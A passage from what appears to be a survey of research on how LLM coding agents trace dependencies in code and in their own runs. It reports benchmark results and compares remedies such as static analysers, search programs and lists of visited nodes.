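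In *Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026), the agent has to find the relevant files itself in a generated Python program of 27 to 30 files. It has 20 actions, such as opening a file or searching for a name, and after every three it writes out its current map of the dependencies between files. The table gives the F1 score of the final map and the percentage of each kind of link that the agent found, over three programs.

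| Agent | F1 | Imports (150 links) | Function calls (39) | Data flow (16) | Links set in a configuration file (19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.676 | 69 | 15 | 31 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.664 | 56 | 15 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.470 | 47 | 18 | 0 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.321 | 27 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Simple program with fixed rules | 0.577 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Data-flow links, where one file's output feeds another, require the agent to combine what it reads in several files, and most agents found few of them. But they did no better on function calls, which are visible in the body of one function, so the number of hops cannot fully explain the misses. Labelling probably explains some of them. A link counts only if the agent also names its kind, and a file that calls another usually imports it as well, so an agent can label a call as an import. Of the 40 wrong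 links that Gemini 2.5 Flash reported, 45% had the wrong kind and only two were made up.

Choosing the wrong files explains little of the best agent's shortfall. When Sapunov supplied the 20 best-connected files, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose only to 0.737. With every file supplied at once, its score fell to 0.457, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash's improved to 0.696. Some agents also lost links they had already found, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped 12 correct ones between one map and the next. Each agent explored each program only once, so small differences between agents are unreliable.

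### Following dependencies

Few studies vary chain length directly. *LooGLE v2* (2025) does so for code, with 100 questions at each depth, and reports that accuracy fell consistently as the chain of function calls grew from two to four.

In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) give an agent a set of tools without showing it the graph of dependencies between them. Each tool needs certain values as input and returns one value. To obtain a target value, the agent must work out which tools depend on which and call them in a valid order. A tool that receives a wrong input returns a wrong value without warning.

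GPT-5 succeeded on 72.5% of tasks that required five tools, 38.2% of those that required ten and 15.0% of those that required 20. Longer tasks offer more chances for error at any depth, so the effect of depth is clearer among tasks that required the same number of tools. On tasks that required ten, GPT-5 succeeded almost 90% of the time at depth 1, where the last tool takes its inputs directly from the other nine, and less than 30% of the time at depths 4 to 8. It did slightly better than that when the graph was close to a single line, just as reasoning models did better on chain graphs.

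About 80% of GPT-5's faulty calls used a value it had not yet obtained, and the rest used a wrong value. Irrelevant tools that accepted or returned the same kinds of value caused the most trouble.

Tests on real code changes give much lower scores. Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025), in *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*, took 40 sets of changes from Java projects and asked GPT-5 what else would have to change, directly or indirectly. The median F1 was zero, but GPT-5 could reach the code only through web search, which is far worse access than a coding agent normally has. In *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026) first used a program to list the code connected to the change, then had three agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash refine the list. This reached an F1 of 29.1% on 263 sets of changes.

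Both studies compare the model's answer with what developers edited. Suppose the change to `parse_date` required an edit only in `read_row`. An agent that correctly traced all six affected functions would have a precision of one in six and an F1 of 29%. The low scores therefore show that models predict edits poorly, but they don't measure how well models trace calls.

None of this work shows coding agents failing on call chains of dozens of hops. The expectation that they would comes from graph puzzles, in which a model reads a fixed list of edges and has no tools. An agent can reopen a file, repeat a search or run the tests, and most real graphs are shallow, but the agent doesn't start with a complete list of edges. The puzzles are a better guide to how an agent might lose track of a search than to how often it will.

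### Long tasks with the plan given

An agent can also fail because it loses track of its own results, even when it knows what to do. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolates this problem with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the user names a word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total. If the total is 12 and the next word has the value −5, the answer is 7.

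Without written reasoning, all but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even Qwen3 32B, the best open model in this test, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models also became less accurate at single steps as the task went on. A step counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so this decline is not simply the result of earlier errors being carried forward.

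To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100, while smaller ones had become less accurate. Adding errors to the history made new errors more likely in models of every size. They call this self-conditioning, and suspect it happens because a model trained to continue text will continue a record of mistakes with more mistakes.

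The reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing old turns from the history also helped models without reasoning, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve it.

Another test measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six words.

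These results overstate how well a model would follow a path. The plan lists every word in advance, so the model can add the numbers in any order, and an error in the total never changes which word it looks up next. On a path, one wrong node sends all the later lookups to the wrong place.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) is a later and harder test of this kind. It has a model compute MD5, a checksum, through 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier ones, and presents the result as evidence against the view that compounding errors make such long sequences impossible. The method repeats the basic arithmetic operations and compares the answers, so the test measures the model together with this error check. *LEAD* (2026), however, finds that models given the solution method in the prompt still fail on long puzzles unless the system splits the puzzles into parts.

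*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) helps locate the weakness by testing the same family of Qwen3 models on a counter that the model writes and reads back at every step. Inserting blocks of text into the history harmed the counter far more than it harmed the model's processing of the current item.

### What the remedies fix

Developers can move parts of the search out of the model, and each part they move removes a different kind of failure.

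| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write and run a search program | Losing track during the search | The program's input lacks links or contains false ones |
| Query a static analyser or graph database | Overlooking explicit calls | Some links exist only at run time, and the agent may not make the query |
| Keep a list of visited nodes or known values | Loops, repeats and forgotten results | A node may never get onto the list, and a wrong value may stay on it |
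| Check each link against the source | Invented links | Overlooked links stay missing |

There is strong evidence that search programs help when the graph is already in the prompt. On GrAlgoBench, models that usually miscounted the nodes within a few hops were almost perfect once they could run code. The main weakness of this approach is that the program needs a correct graph as input. If the graph omitted the call from `read_row`, even a correct program would return `show_calendar` and stop, as the agent that searched by hand did. Models often extract a graph from the prompt incorrectly, as the tests on graphs of up to 10,000 nodes showed.

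A static analyser, a program that inspects source code without running it, can supply the links instead. For Python, Liu and colleagues cite accuracies of 77.4% to 99.2%, so it isn't perfect either. It can also be slow. In their tests, a method that maps the whole program took about 15 minutes per task to prepare its index, while theirs took about a minute and a half.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, used an analyser to add comments to code that list each function's callers and callees. OpenAI's Codex agent then looked for the functions responsible for reported bugs. With the comments, the share of bugs for which its top five guesses included every responsible function rose by 2.2 percentage points, and the variation between runs fell by about half. In a pilot on 20 tasks, the agent rarely used the same information when it was available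 through an optional tool, and kept to text search. An agent built around a code graph scored 59.5% on this measure, compared with 83.2% for Codex with text search alone. The two agents differ in many other ways, so the gap is not evidence that the graph hurt performance.

Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, gave a small Qwen model a text file showing which tests depend on which code, including through chains of up to three calls. In 100 bug-fixing tasks, the share of previously working tests that the model's changes broke fell from 6.08% to 1.82%. But 390 of the 407 fewer broken tests came from just two tasks, and in one of those the agent with the file produced no fix at all. The share of patches that broke something did not fall, with 26 of 86 doing so without the file and 25 of 74 with it. The agent searched the file as ordinary text. Alonso and colleagues had started with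 a graph database and later made it optional.

The best evidence on written memory comes from Maekawa and colleagues, who listed all the values the agent had obtained so far after every tool call. This added no information but raised GPT-5's success rate on five-tool tasks from 62.5% to 81.3%. Two of the other models gained little or did slightly worse. The list also repeated any wrong values. Sapunov likewise found that the benefit varied by model. Keeping an agent's earlier maps in view raised GPT-5.3-Codex's F1 score from 0.538 to 0.676 but did not improve Gemini 2.5 Flash's score.

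The system of Liu and colleagues keeps a list of visited functions and checks each link. Ordinary program code maintains the list, so the model cannot loop through the same functions. The check discards a callee if the project contains no function of that name. This catches invented functions, but a false link to a real one would pass. For example, if a function calls `match` from a standard Python library and the project defines its own `match`, the check would accept a link to the project's version.

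Such a check also cannot recover an overlooked link. Overlooking links was the most common error when DeepSeek-R1 wrongly reported that no path existed. Finding them requires a second source, such as a record of the calls made while the program's tests run, which would reveal some of the missing links, but only in the branches that the tests reach.

### An agent's run as a graph

An agent's steps also depend on one another. A booking agent might read a price, reserve a room and confirm the booking. If the price changes before the last step, the confirmation relies on an outdated value even though every action ran in the right order. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) represents a run as a graph with two kinds of edge. Execution edges record what happened in what order, and dependency edges record which earlier step each step relied on.

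Logs seldom record which earlier steps a step relies on, so Zhao infers this from traces of access. For instance, a step that opens a file is treated as depending on the last step that touched that file. Each dependency edge is labeled to show whether the access appeared in the log, was recorded by extra logging, or was assumed.

*GRADE* tests whether the shape of a graph like this predicts that a run failed. This is easier than locating the step that caused the failure, which the graph might also help with. The baseline is a simple model that uses only the size of the run, such as its number of steps and tool calls. Zhao scores predictions by the chance that a failed run gets a higher risk estimate than a successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. Adding four summaries of the dependency edges raised the score by 0.046, 0.085 and 0.142 on three collections of runs. On the other three, it made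 no difference or lowered the score slightly.

Zhao then rewired the graphs so that each step kept its number of dependencies but depended on different earlier steps. Zhao had predicted that the true graphs would do better than the rewired ones, but they did not, with an average difference of −0.0003 across the six collections. On one collection, a graph that simply linked each step to the one before it scored 0.827, compared with 0.804 for the true graph.

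The gain may therefore come mostly from how many earlier steps each step relies on, rather than which ones. The test could easily have missed an effect of which steps they are, because two of the four summaries depend only on the counts and cannot change when the graph is rewired. Zhao leaves the separate problem of finding the faulty step to other systems. Two of these, CHIEF and FALAT, use dependency structures to find faulty steps in Who&When, a collection of failed runs.
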